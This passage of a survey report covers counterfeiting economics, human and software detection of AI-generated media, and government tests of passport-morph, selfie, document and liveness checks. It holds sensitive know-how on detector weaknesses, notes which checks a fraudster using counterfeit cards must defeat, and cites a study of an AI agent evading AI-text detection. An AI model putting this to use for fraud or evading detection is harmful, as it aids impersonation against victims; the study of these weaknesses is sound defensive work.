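where $g$ is the checker's ability, $\Delta q$ is the gap in quality at stake and $c_v$ is the cost of checking. As imitations improve and the gap narrows, checking stops being worth its cost. In Quercioli and Smith's model, better fakes make people look harder. The two differ over what the victim loses. A counterfeit note is worth nothing once somebody discovers it, however good it looks, but a reader who accepts a competent machine-written product review may lose very little. Penalties can keep the gap wide, and the paper gives legal practice as an example.

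The effect of forgery tools also depends on whether they help everyone equally. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) model an employer who reads application materials that candidates can inflate with some effort. If every candidate could inflate them equally easily, the employer could raise the standard until only the stronger candidates found it worth meeting. The materials lose their value as the ability to inflate them varies more widely among candidates with similar credentials, because a strong application may then show only that the candidate is good with the tools. In the limit, no hiring rule that uses the materials does better than ranking candidates by credentials and work history.

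Making applications easier for everyone to inflate, without widening the spread in ability, does not meet the condition for this result. Qian and Yu also assume that among candidates with the same credentials, skill at inflating an application is unrelated to skill at the job. They cite evidence that AI helps weaker writers and applicants most, which could make the assumption false in practice.

### What the banknote model leaves out

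Forgers in Quercioli and Smith's model always face a penalty. In the worked example, the legal loss of 10 protects notes worth 5 or less, since two of them could never bring in more than 10. Someone fabricating documents in a country that will not prosecute may expect no such loss, and without it, low value no longer protects an item from forgery. Setting the loss to zero raises the share of fakes only from 23% to 28% among notes worth 20, but from zero to 57% among notes worth 5. For notes worth less than 1.6, the formula gives a share above 100%, so no equilibrium of this kind exists.

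A person who accepts a fake banknote usually bears the loss, so they have a good reason to check it. With other fakes, the checker and the victim are often different people. A bank clerk who opens an account for an impostor may lose nothing, while the person whose name is on the account loses a great deal. If the checker bears only half the loss, the share of fakes doubles under the formula for $\kappa$, from 23% to 45% in the example, even though no one's technology has changed. Catalini and colleagues similarly conclude that firms using AI systems verify too little, because each firm pays the full cost of its own verification but bears only part of the harm from errors. Their remedies include strict liability and compulsory insurance, which make the firm pay for more of the harm.

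The model also assumes that receivers never mistake a genuine note for a fake. Other kinds of checks do make this mistake, and each false refusal may lose the checker a customer or a sale. If checking more carefully produces more false refusals, people will check less carefully. Forgers' costs would still determine the catch rate, so by the model's logic fakes would have to become more common before people checked thoroughly enough to reach it.

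Honest people can also object to being checked. Kahn and Roberds (2008), in *Credit and identity theft*, model lenders who decide how closely to monitor borrowers. Some identity theft remains in equilibrium because preventing more of it would require costly or invasive monitoring. Their results suggest that better technology will not remove this trade-off between theft and monitoring.

Digital signatures do not fit the model either. Quercioli and Smith assume that better fakes always take more effort to catch, but verifying a signature takes the same effort however good the imitation is. If every genuine item carried one, the marginal cost of checking would be close to zero, and the formula would therefore predict a share of fakes close to zero.

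Partial signing has a side effect on the items that remain unsigned. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the credibility of an unsigned political recording that has passed a detector with a 5% false reject rate. Suppose that 10% of all recordings are synthetic, that none of these carries a valid signature, and that the detector catches 80% of them. If no genuine recordings are signed either, a recording that passes is 98% likely to be genuine. If 90% of genuine recordings are signed, an unsigned one that passes is only 81% likely to be genuine. The calculation is

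$$\frac{0.9\times 0.1\times 0.95}{0.9\times 0.1\times 0.95 + 0.1\times 0.2} \approx 0.81.$$

A bystander whose phone doesn't sign videos would thus become less credible because other people's phones do. The calculation treats the share of synthetic recordings as fixed, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that campaigns and platforms choose it. If voters came to ignore unsigned recordings, signing could reduce that share, and unsigned recordings would then regain some credibility.

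### Money that loses value instead

Quercioli and Smith hold the value of a note fixed, which they argue is harmless when one note in 10,000 is fake but would matter if counterfeiting were much more common. The assumption fails in the worked example if the same outlay buys five times the original quality, because the formula then puts the share of fakes at 113%. People would presumably stop accepting notes at face value before that point.

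Other models let the value of money adjust. Nosal and Wallace (2007), in *A model of (the threat of) counterfeiting*, concluded that nobody will accept money if counterfeiting is cheap enough. Li and Rocheteau (2008), in *On the Threat of Counterfeiting*, used a very similar model and found that money survives at any positive cost of counterfeiting, provided people value trade enough for money to work in the first place. Their result does not assume any punishment for forgers.

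In their basic model, a buyer offers a note to a seller who can't tell whether it is genuine. Making a fake costs $k$, a buyer meets a seller with probability $1-m$, where $m$ is the share of people who hold genuine money, and receiving a quantity $q$ of goods is worth $u(q)$ to the buyer. Forging a note to obtain that quantity is unprofitable if

$$(1-m)\,u(q) \le k.$$

A buyer with genuine money can therefore ask for a quantity small enough to meet this condition. The seller reasons that nobody would have paid $k$ for so little, concludes that the note is genuine and accepts it. Even a very small $k$ allows some trade, so money keeps some value.

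Li and Rocheteau disagree with Nosal and Wallace about how sellers interpret an offer. They say that sellers in the earlier model think a note is equally likely to be genuine whatever the buyer asks for, so a buyer with a genuine note gains nothing by asking for less.

Money can survive and still be worth very little, however. Li and Rocheteau also prove that its value falls to zero as the cost of counterfeiting, $k$, approaches zero. Their numerical examples use the utility function $u(q) = 2\sqrt{q}$ and a discount rate of 10%. If half the population holds money, these make the quantity in each trade equal to $k^2$ for any $k$ below 1, so a fall in $k$ from 1 to 0.1 shrinks each trade to a hundredth of its former size.

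Nobody counterfeits in this version of the model. The only damage is that trades become smaller, so counting fakes would not reveal it. Something similar could happen to photographs or documents. If anyone could fabricate a convincing one for almost nothing, people might still accept them for small matters where nobody would bother to cheat, but demand other evidence for anything important.

Li and Rocheteau extend the model in two ways that allow fakes to appear. In one, sellers sometimes set the terms of trade and accept fakes they cannot recognise. Making genuine money easier to recognise then raises its value and improves welfare. But when fakes are very hard to spot, a small improvement can also increase counterfeiting, because more valuable money is more attractive to forge.

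*Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange* (Fung and Shao, 2011), written for the Bank of Canada, departs further from Quercioli and Smith's theorem. In its model, a higher cost of checking tends to reduce counterfeiting. Sellers can stay out of the market, and when checking is expensive they enter only if a larger share of buyers carry genuine money. Receivers in Quercioli and Smith's model cannot stay out, because the volume of trade is fixed. Cheaper checking therefore has the clearest benefit where people cannot avoid trading, and its effect on the number of fakes is less certain where they can refuse to trade.

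## Experiments on people and detection software

In Quercioli and Smith's model, people who accept banknotes can catch any share of the fakes if they make enough effort. Effort seems to help much less with AI-made faces, voices and prose. Most people in controlled experiments do only somewhat better than guessing, and brief training raises their accuracy by a few percentage points at best. Software can be far more accurate, but mainly on fakes that resemble its training examples.

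### Faces, images and video

In the standard experiment, participants see a mixture of real and generated items, often in equal numbers, and label each one as real or generated. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 51 such experiments on still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, and people did better on real faces than on fakes. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to accuracy on any particular kind of fake.

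Some of that variation comes from the generator. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 people aged 18 to 30 40 faces for 2.75 seconds each. Half were photographs and half came from Adobe Firefly, a general image generator. Participants were right 65.5% of the time. They mistook 43% of the fakes for real faces and 26% of the real faces for fakes.

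People found faces from StyleGAN3, a specialised face generator, much harder to detect. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary participants caught only 31% of them. When ordinary participants saw a real face beside a generated one and had to pick the fake, they chose correctly 42% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the generated faces tended to look more real than the photographs. Even "super-recognisers", people with exceptional memory for faces, scored only 54%, which was not reliably better than chance.

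Studies using pictures of whole scenes give mixed results. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, a Microsoft study, collected about 287,000 judgments from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. They did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites an experiment in which 50,444 participants recognised 76% of the synthetic photographs and 74% of the authentic ones. All the pictures in that experiment showed people, from close portraits to group scenes.

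In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) asked 87 people to judge whether 36 short video clips were real or AI-generated. Half came from recent generators such as Google's Veo 3. Average accuracy was 60%, and viewers often mistook nature clips for AI. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which three reviewers judged each of 17,850 clips and could also answer "uncertain". They recognised 60.3% of the generated clips and 71.9% of the real ones.

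It is unclear how much looking longer helps. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants needed more than ten seconds on average to do meaningfully better than chance on portraits, whereas Ivory's participants did so after less than three seconds.

### Cloned voices

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. To be useful in a fraudulent phone call, it has to sound both human and like that person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested these two qualities separately, using clones of 220 speakers made with a commercial service from ElevenLabs.

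In the first test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the speaker was the same. Nobody had told them that some of the voices were synthetic. The median listener said the speaker was the same in 83% of pairs containing a clone and its real counterpart, 100% of pairs containing two real clips of one person, and 11% of pairs containing two different people with similar voices. In the second test, another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, and did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech.

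Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even worse at telling clones from real voices. Their 50 listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 50 listeners heard the same real recordings mixed with generic AI voices, which don't imitate a particular person and are easier to spot, and labelled 81% of the real recordings as human. The false reject rate for the same recordings was therefore twice as high when they were mixed with clones (38%) as when they were mixed with generic voices (19%).

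Being good at spotting fake faces does not make someone good at spotting fake voices. Ivory and colleagues tested the same people on both, and performance on faces explained only about 2% of the variation in performance on voices. Average accuracy on voices was 54%. Participants' confidence somewhat predicted their accuracy on faces but barely did so on voices.

| Study | Material | Real items recognised | Fakes recognised |
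|---|---|---|---|
| Ivory and colleagues | Faces | 74% | 57% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Cloned voices | 56% | 51% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 67% | 61% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Cloned voices | 62% | 42% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Video | 72% | 60% |

None of these groups came close to the 10% limit that NIST sets on each kind of error for document-checking software.

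### Whether training helps

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US government intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on the typical flaws of generated images. Each analyst judged about 40 images before the lesson and about 40 more after it. One group started with image set A and the other with set B, so both trained and untrained analysts judged each set. The paper reports that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mostly because analysts mistook fewer real photographs for generated ones.

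The paper's own regression results imply a gain smaller than the reported 9 points. That figure is the difference between one group's improvement of about 10 points and the other's of about 1, and it arises largely because one set of images was harder than the other. On the same images, trained judges did 5 or 6 points better than untrained ones, with a gain of about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 on real ones. That is still a useful gain from a half-hour lesson, but it does not support the claim that the lesson worked mainly by restoring trust in real pictures.

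Other training has made people more suspicious without making them much more discerning. In Gray's experiments, five minutes of instruction and feedback raised the share of fake faces that ordinary participants caught from 31% to 51%, but they then called about half of the real faces fake too, so they still could not tell the two apart. Super-recognisers went from catching 41% of fakes to 64% after training, and performed clearly above chance. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, which had 184 participants, training improved average accuracy by 3.7 points but also made accuracy on real faces worse.

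People may find it harder to learn to detect synthetic voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI". The listeners barely improved at telling the two apart, but after the training their brain activity differed between human and synthetic speech within a tenth of a second. Their brains were therefore registering differences in the sound that the listeners could not use in their judgments.

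Average accuracy was 62.2% across the experiments in Stockner's analysis that tried to improve detection. The Kamali, Gray and Yang teams all tested people right after the lesson, using the kinds of fake it had covered. It is still unknown whether the skill lasts or carries over to the next generator.

### Software on familiar and unfamiliar fakes

Detection software learns from examples, and its accuracy depends heavily on whether the test items come from the same source as those examples. DeepfakeBench, a standard test for detectors of manipulated faces, measures accuracy on items from the same source and from different ones. Erokhin and Komendantova list its results for 14 detectors published between 2018 and 2022, all trained on one collection of manipulated videos. These detectors are old, but their results still illustrate how accuracy depends on the source.

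| Detector | AUROC on familiar material | AUROC on unfamiliar material |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.945 | 0.772 |
| SPSL | 0.941 | 0.788 |
| Face X-ray | 0.939 | 0.699 |
| MesoInception | 0.757 | 0.736 |

SPSL had the best score of the 14 programs on unfamiliar material. Face X-ray, which looks for the seams left when one face is blended into another picture, scored nearly as well as the leaders on familiar videos. On unfamiliar videos it scored below MesoInception, a small program that had done much worse on the familiar ones, so a buyer who compared the two only on familiar fakes would have picked the wrong one for unfamiliar fakes.

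Speech detectors have done worse. *Warning*, a 2023 study of English and Mandarin speech, found that detectors separated real from fake clips perfectly when the test material resembled their training data. On unfamiliar material their AUROC was 0.25, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means they usually ranked real clips as more suspicious than fake ones. Human listeners scored about 0.75.

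This kind of failure has a different cause from the mathematical limit on AUROC. An image from a new generator may contain plenty of evidence of its origin that the detector has not yet been trained to recognize. The checker can correct this by training the detector on the new generator's output, as Aczel and colleagues did, but must collect new examples and retrain it each time a forger changes tools.

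Detection is also harder on files that have circulated online, because platforms and users compress, crop and resize them. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark that Chandra and colleagues published in 2025, consists of items that people had shared or submitted for checking. Kamali and colleagues report that leading open-source detectors reached F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.77 on its images. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of fakes caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. A program that called everything fake would score 0.67 on a set that was half fake. Commercial detectors did better on the benchmark than open-source ones but worse than professional forensic analysts.

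*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with detection software. The software did better than the 2,203 students who rated still faces, but people did better than the software on video. All the fake faces came from one generator, StyleGAN2, and generators of that type often leave a consistent trace that software can detect. In video, people can draw on expression, movement and speech together.

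### Text

Readers can hardly recognise AI-written prose. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people and found no reliable difference between their ratings of human and machine text for any of the six language models tested. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies of text, images and voices, names only two in which people were clearly better than chance, and both used text. One was a study of Hungarian stories. In the other, people who had been warned that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were about 85% accurate. Unlike readers of a finished article, they could ask questions.

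A smaller test reported in November 2025 shows that honest writers can be wrongly suspected of using AI. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters could call a text human, AI or a mixture. Of 30 texts written entirely by people, they called 13 AI-written, 12 mixed and only 5 human. Of 30 written entirely by AI, they correctly identified 3.

The best software does far better. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) cites several recent studies in which leading commercial detectors had false reject rates close to zero and missed few AI texts. Those rates may not hold for every newer model. In the paper's own tests, Pangram detected 77% of ordinary output from Claude Opus 5, a false accept rate of about 23%. When the AI agent tried to evade detection, the detection rate fell to 24%, although each text then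 cost up to 30 times as much to produce.

If false accusations are as rare as those studies found, a university or journal can still act on a flag with some confidence, but it can be much less confident in a pass.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the support or credibility that someone caught by genuine evidence keeps by calling it fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians, followed by an invented response from the politician. In some responses, the politician said that nobody can know what is true any more. In others, the politician blamed opponents and called on supporters to rally.

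Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician, including among supporters of the other party, when people read about the scandal in a written report. They worked better than an apology or silence. They largely failed when the scandal was shown on video. Neither kind lowered people's general trust in the media.

People may treat a recording as evidence and a written report as somebody's word, which would explain the difference between text and video. Video may lose that advantage, because the surveys predate current video tools and viewers now have more reason to suspect that a video is synthetic. In Lavan's experiment, listeners grew more doubtful of real recordings when the fakes around them improved. Kamali's analysts, before their training, rejected more than a third of the real photographs they saw. People today may be more likely to believe a politician who disowns a genuine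 recording than those Schiff and her co-authors surveyed, but only repeating the experiment with current video could establish that.

### How laboratory tests differ from real checking

Researchers choose what share of the items in a test are generated, and in the crisis-video test it was about 90% of the clips. Reviewers who labelled a clip "generated" were right 96% of the time. If they made errors at the same rates on a news feed in which 1% of clips were generated, fewer than 3% of their "generated" labels would be right.

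People's error rates might well stay the same when the share of fakes changes. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, varied that share in experiments with 2,215 people and found no significant effect on how well participants told real speeches from fabricated ones.

Participants also know that they are looking for fakes. People ordinarily assume that what they see and hear is genuine unless something makes them suspicious, and Ivory and colleagues point out that the instructions in a detection experiment make them suspicious in advance. Someone scrolling through a feed or answering a call from a relative gets no such warning, so the false accept rate outside the laboratory could be considerably higher.

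The fakes used in experiments also differ from those made by real forgers. Researchers need a large, uniform set, so they generate hundreds of items by one procedure. A forger needs only one fake that works, and can discard the rest and choose the victim and the moment. But many real forgers are careless. Average results for laboratory fakes may therefore overstate the danger from careless forgers and understate the danger from those with a lot to gain.

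Experiments also remove most of what people normally use to judge a claim, such as who sent it, whether it fits what they know and whether anyone else has reported it. Familiarity with the speaker seems to help, since Barrington and colleagues note that people consistently reached 80% or more when judging political speeches, where they knew the speakers and their way of talking. In *Warning*, averaging many listeners' answers to each clip raised the AUROC from about 0.75 for individuals to about 0.95. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) notes that experiments usually test people alone on a fixed set of items, whereas members of online forums examine suspicious media together.

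Such checking takes time, and experiments rarely impose realistic time limits. Hany Farid, a forensic scientist who co-wrote the study with Barrington, still trusts his professional analyses but has begun to fail some of his own perceptual tests. According to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), he told students that a typical social media post gets half its attention in under 90 seconds and that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over." A correct verdict the next day may still matter to a court, but it comes too late for most people who saw the post.

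Sometimes it is safest to act before knowing whether an image is real. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, somebody posted an AI-generated picture that showed a railway bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until staff had inspected the bridge. Kamali and colleagues, who describe the case, report that this delayed 32 services.

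## Government tests of identity documents and biometrics

Someone who checks identity documents can usually take a new photograph of the applicant, and the office that issued the genuine document has a record of it. Participants in most deepfake experiments had neither advantage. NIST and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) have both tested how well software uses such advantages. The best programs compare a live face with a genuine document very accurately, but most programs are much less reliable at deciding whether the document or its photograph is genuine.

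### Morphed passport photos

A face morph is a photograph that blends the faces of two or more people. If a passport office accepts one, both people can use the passport, because each looks enough like the picture to satisfy a border guard or a face recognition system. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, call such a passport a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. Its paper, hologram and number are all real, and the issuer will confirm them, so it passes most of the usual checks.

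The risk arises where applicants supply their own photographs. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* describes a case presented by an official from Slovenia's interior ministry. In 2020, several passengers on one flight got through automated border gates with morphed passports before a Polish border guard noticed one of them. The holders of such passports wanted refugee status in Canada and had paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros. Some morphing software is free, so the price probably reflected the value of the passport and the legal risk more than the cost of making the photograph.

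Nobody knows how common morphs are. Ngan and Grother note that the known cases were discovered through ordinary border and immigration work, and that agencies can hardly measure the problem without detection software.

Better face recognition has not solved the problem of morphs. In Grother (2025), in *Biometrics for Digital Identity*, a leading program matches one morph to both contributors, with scores that two random strangers would reach less than once in two million comparisons. Over seven years, five leading developers' programs became much better at recognising people but little, if at all, less vulnerable to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, a report on a May 2026 workshop. This is probably because a good matcher has to accept a person despite ageing, bad lighting and a new haircut, and a morph resembles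 both people. Training doesn't seem to help border guards much either, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

### Detectors with and without a trusted photo

NIST tests two classes of software designed to detect morphs. A single-image detector has only the suspect photograph, as when a passport office receives an application by post. It searches for traces that morphing software tends to leave, such as inconsistent skin texture. A differential detector measures how much the face in the suspect photograph differs from the face in a photograph the agency knows to be genuine, such as one just taken by a camera at the border. Two pictures of the same person should be very similar, but a morph is partly a picture of somebody else.

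Developers never see NIST's test images, which range from crude morphs to ones with no visible flaws. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a false reject rate of 1%. The one exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs in a set that NIST had made with Bologna's own technique.

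Single-image detectors have improved a lot since then, but mainly on morphs made by software represented in their training data. In August 2025 NIST reported that the best of them catch up to 100% of those morphs, again at a false reject rate of 1%, but that the share can fall well below 40% for morphs from unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors caught between 72% and 90% across all the morphing methods.

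| | Single-image detectors | Differential detectors |
|---|---|---|
| What they need | The suspect photo | The suspect photo and a trusted one |
| Familiar morphs caught, best cases | Up to 100% | 72–90% |
| Unfamiliar morphs caught | Can be well below 40% | 72–90% |

Deepfake detectors show the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar fakes in the laboratory, but here a trusted reference largely closes it because the differential detector learns about faces, which don't change when a forger uses new software.

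Progress on differential detection looks slower. The software already caught 64% to 91% of morphs in 2023, according to *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides on the website of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). At the May 2026 workshop, Mei Ngan of NIST cited a leading differential detector that catches about 72% of morphs and wrongly flags one genuine photo in a hundred. However, NIST keeps making the test harder by adding new kinds of morph, most recently two from diffusion models, a type of image generator, so a steady score can hide some improvement.

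Grother also says that differential detectors miss morphs of two people who look alike, and raise false alarms when the passport's owner has aged since the photo was taken.

Developers' own tests give more flattering results. *Media Intelligence Platform*, a paper from October 2026, reports an average equal error rate of 3.58% across several morphing methods for a single-image detector trained on varied morphs to help it cope with new ones. The equal error rate is the point where the false accept and false reject rates are the same, so this detector would wrongly flag 3.58% of genuine photographs. Lowering that to the 1% that NIST uses would mean missing more morphs.

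### The cost of false alarms

Grother suggests that perhaps 0.01% or 0.1% of the people who use a biometric system are attackers, but stresses that the share varies. Suppose a passport office receives a million applications, of which 100 contain a morph. A detector that catches 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photos would catch 72 morphs and flag about 10,000 honest applicants, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

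Each alarm takes work to resolve. Ngan and Grother's procedure for a suspect application includes inspecting the photo and its file data, comparing the photo with the applicant's earlier pictures, and searching the whole database. If doubt remains, the passport office asks the applicant to come in for a supervised photograph. The database search is promising because many passport offices already have the software for it. A genuine renewal photo should match the applicant's old photos very closely, but a morph will match them less well and may also match another person.

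The guidance therefore suggests that an office where morphs are probably rare set the detector's threshold by the number of alarms its staff can review in a day. The number of morphs that get through then depends on the staffing budget. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the web page with the agency's current results, now compares detectors at a false reject rate of 0.3%. In the example, this would cut the false alarms to about 3,000, but the detector would miss more morphs.

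Ngan has proposed running morph detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. This would not delay honest travellers and would give agencies their first real estimate of how common morphs are.

### Matching a selfie to a document

A bank or government website that checks identity remotely usually asks for a photo of an identity card and a selfie. Software must then decide whether the card is genuine, whether the selfie shows a live person, and whether the two faces match. DHS tested software on each task separately in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, held at the Maryland Test Facility, and released the results in stages. Each test had a minimum standard, the "threshold", and a stricter "goal". DHS withholds the companies' names, so the only ones known are those that identified themselves, mostly because they had done well.

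For the matching track, 1,632 volunteers took selfies, and 16 systems compared them with photographs of genuine US state identity cards. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* lists the phones as an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. To meet the threshold, a system had to reject no more than 5% of genuine users and accept no more than 0.05% of impostors. The goal was 1% and 0.01%. The track also limited how often the software could fail to find a usable face in either picture.

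Five of the 16 systems met every goal and ten met every threshold. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that three systems rejected more than half of the genuine users, and that some of the problems started with cropping the face out of the card.

Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, a press release from the company with the best published result, reports 26 false matches in nearly 8 million impostor comparisons, or about one in 300,000. Pairing every volunteer's selfie with everyone else's card on each of the three phones would give almost exactly that many comparisons, so the "impostors" were mostly random strangers and nobody was trying to deceive the system.

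A real impostor would choose a card whose owner looked similar. When DHS counted only pairs of similar age, sex and race, the median system's false match rate was about 11 times as high. Only three systems kept the rate below 0.01%, and Paravision says its system was the only one of the three that also met all the other goals. Shufti, another of the five that met the standard goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons. That is one in 5,000, which is still a low rate for somebody using a borrowed or stolen card.

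### Validating a document from a phone photo

The second track tested whether software could tell genuine cards from counterfeits in smartphone pictures, a design also described in Singal's *Inside DHS’s RIVR* (2026). The counterfeits came from a collaboration with a DHS investigations laboratory. Accounts of the genuine cards differ. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* mentions documents from Maryland and California, while *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, by Microblink, one of the companies in the test, reports more than 2,000 cards from 23 states and Washington, DC.

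Both accounts describe poor results. Five of the seven systems exceeded the threshold for the false accept rate, and four exceeded the one for the false reject rate. Only Microblink, which gives the threshold as 10%, stayed below it on both error rates and on a third measure of how often the software itself failed. NIST also limits each error rate to 10%, so six of these seven products would exceed its limit if they performed the same way in service.

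The next table gives the published rates for three of the systems. Its last column assumes that one card in 1,000 is fake.

| System | Genuine cards rejected | Fakes accepted | Honest applicants refused per fake caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 3.15% | 0.88% | 32 |
| Incode | 0.6% | 13.79% | 7 |
| System 4 (unnamed) | Over 97% | Over 10% | Over 1,000 |

System 4 accepted fewer than 3% of genuine cards and more than 10% of fakes, so it was at least three times as likely to accept a fake card as a genuine one.

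The figures for Microblink and Incode in Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* show a more ordinary trade-off. Among 100,000 applicants, 100 of them with fake documents, Microblink's system would accept about 13 fewer fakes than Incode's and refuse about 2,550 more honest people. Microblink's is therefore the better choice only if accepting a fake does at least 200 times as much harm as refusing an honest applicant. If one document in 100 were fake, that threshold would fall to 20 times. A bank whose accounts attract criminals could reasonably choose a different system from a library issuing cards.

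AI-generated documents may change these rates. Kimery (September 2026) reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the department was extending its programme to target such documents explicitly.

### Detecting spoofed faces

A fraudster with somebody else's card may try to pass the selfie check by showing the camera a picture or a mask of the owner. The third track measured how well software recognises such spoofs. Six of the systems were active, asking the user to do something such as turn their head, while the other twelve were passive and only analysed the image.

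Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* puts the overall results between those of the other two tracks. Eight of the twelve passive systems met the threshold for genuine users rejected, but only one, from Paravision, met the threshold for spoofs accepted. It accepted 1.7% of spoofs and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users, in an average of 2.3 seconds. Three of the six active systems met the threshold for spoofs. Identy.io's accepted none, but it rejected 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit, and took 18 seconds. Idemia's accepted 3.3% of spoofs and rejected 4.8% of genuine users, in 23 seconds.

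Aware announced that no attack in classes A and B had fooled its active system. Identy.io said there were three classes of attack, so Aware's claim leaves one unaccounted for.

All these attacks took place in front of a camera. Grother separates them from injection attacks, in which the fraudster feeds false video straight into the system as if it came from the camera. A low error rate on masks and pictures doesn't show how well a system detects injected video.

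### How a fraudster chooses between the checks

An honest applicant has to pass every check, so the refusals add up. A service that combined a matcher that just met the DHS goal with Microblink's document check and Paravision's passive spoof detector would refuse about 4.6% of honest applicants, if the three systems' errors were independent.

The checks a fraudster must defeat depend on the type of fraud. Someone using a stolen genuine card doesn't have to defeat document validation, but must defeat the face matcher or the spoof detector. If fraudsters put their own faces on counterfeit cards, they will pass both of those without any tricks. Only the document check can stop them, and it was the weakest of the three in the DHS tests. A remote service that buys an excellent face matcher may therefore gain very little protection against counterfeit cards.

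### What a photo of a card leaves out

Document validation is difficult partly because the software can't check most of a card's physical defences. A single phone photo records one side of the card from one angle in ordinary light. It contains no information about texture, and a hologram appears only as a patch of colour. A forger can print that patch, and the forged card only has to look convincing in a compressed image.

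Microblink says that DHS's testers established which cards were genuine by checking all the documents with government equipment that examines them under several kinds of light. The systems in the test had to identify the genuine cards from phone pictures, without that evidence.

A service can recover some of the information a single photo misses by asking for a video while the user tilts the card, or for several pictures with and without flash. These checks take honest users longer and still can't test how the card feels.

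### Signed chips and mobile licences

A checker can authenticate an electronic passport without judging its appearance. The passport's chip stores a digital copy of the printed page and the holder's photograph, along with the issuing state's digital signature, which exposes any change to either. CaraComp's *Biometric Passport Chip Locks the Document, Not Your Face* (2026), an explainer from a face recognition company, says a reader can query the chip from about ten centimetres away. Grother, Ngan and Watson point out in *NIST Symposium* that the chip's photograph is also a better reference for face matching than the printed one.

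The digital signature on a passport chip's data remains valid if all the data is copied onto another chip. To detect such copies, many passports contain a secret key that never leaves the chip. The passport reader sends a new challenge each time, and a copied chip can't respond correctly because it lacks the key.

A mobile driving licence works in a similar way. The issuing authority signs the licence data, and the holder's phone uses its own key to prove that the data belong on that device. The phone can also share a single fact, such as that the holder is over 21, without revealing the address. These protections apply only when the checker's device reads the signed data. If the holder just shows the licence on a screen, the checker sees only a picture, which a forger can imitate more cheaply than a plastic card.

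Signing shifts the opportunity for forgery from when a document is checked to when it is issued. Grother's slides show an identity card with a government signature under the question "but where did the photo come from?" If the passport office accepted a morph, the chip holds a validly signed morph. Remote issue carries the same risk because, as Ngan and Grother warn, applicants can submit manipulated pictures from their own phones. A mobile licence issued after a selfie and a photo of a card can be no more reliable than that check.

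The forger then needs to deceive only one office, but success is worth much more because every later checker will accept the signed document. Authorities can supervise a few thousand issuing offices more easily than every bank, hotel and website that checks documents.

### Voice as an identifier

Some banks identify callers by voice, using software that decides whether the caller is the same speaker as in a stored recording. Voice clones usually passed this test with Barrington's human listeners. Grother notes that anyone can copy faces from social media, whereas fingerprints and irises are hard to collect. Voice samples are also easy to obtain, since many people have posted videos of themselves talking.

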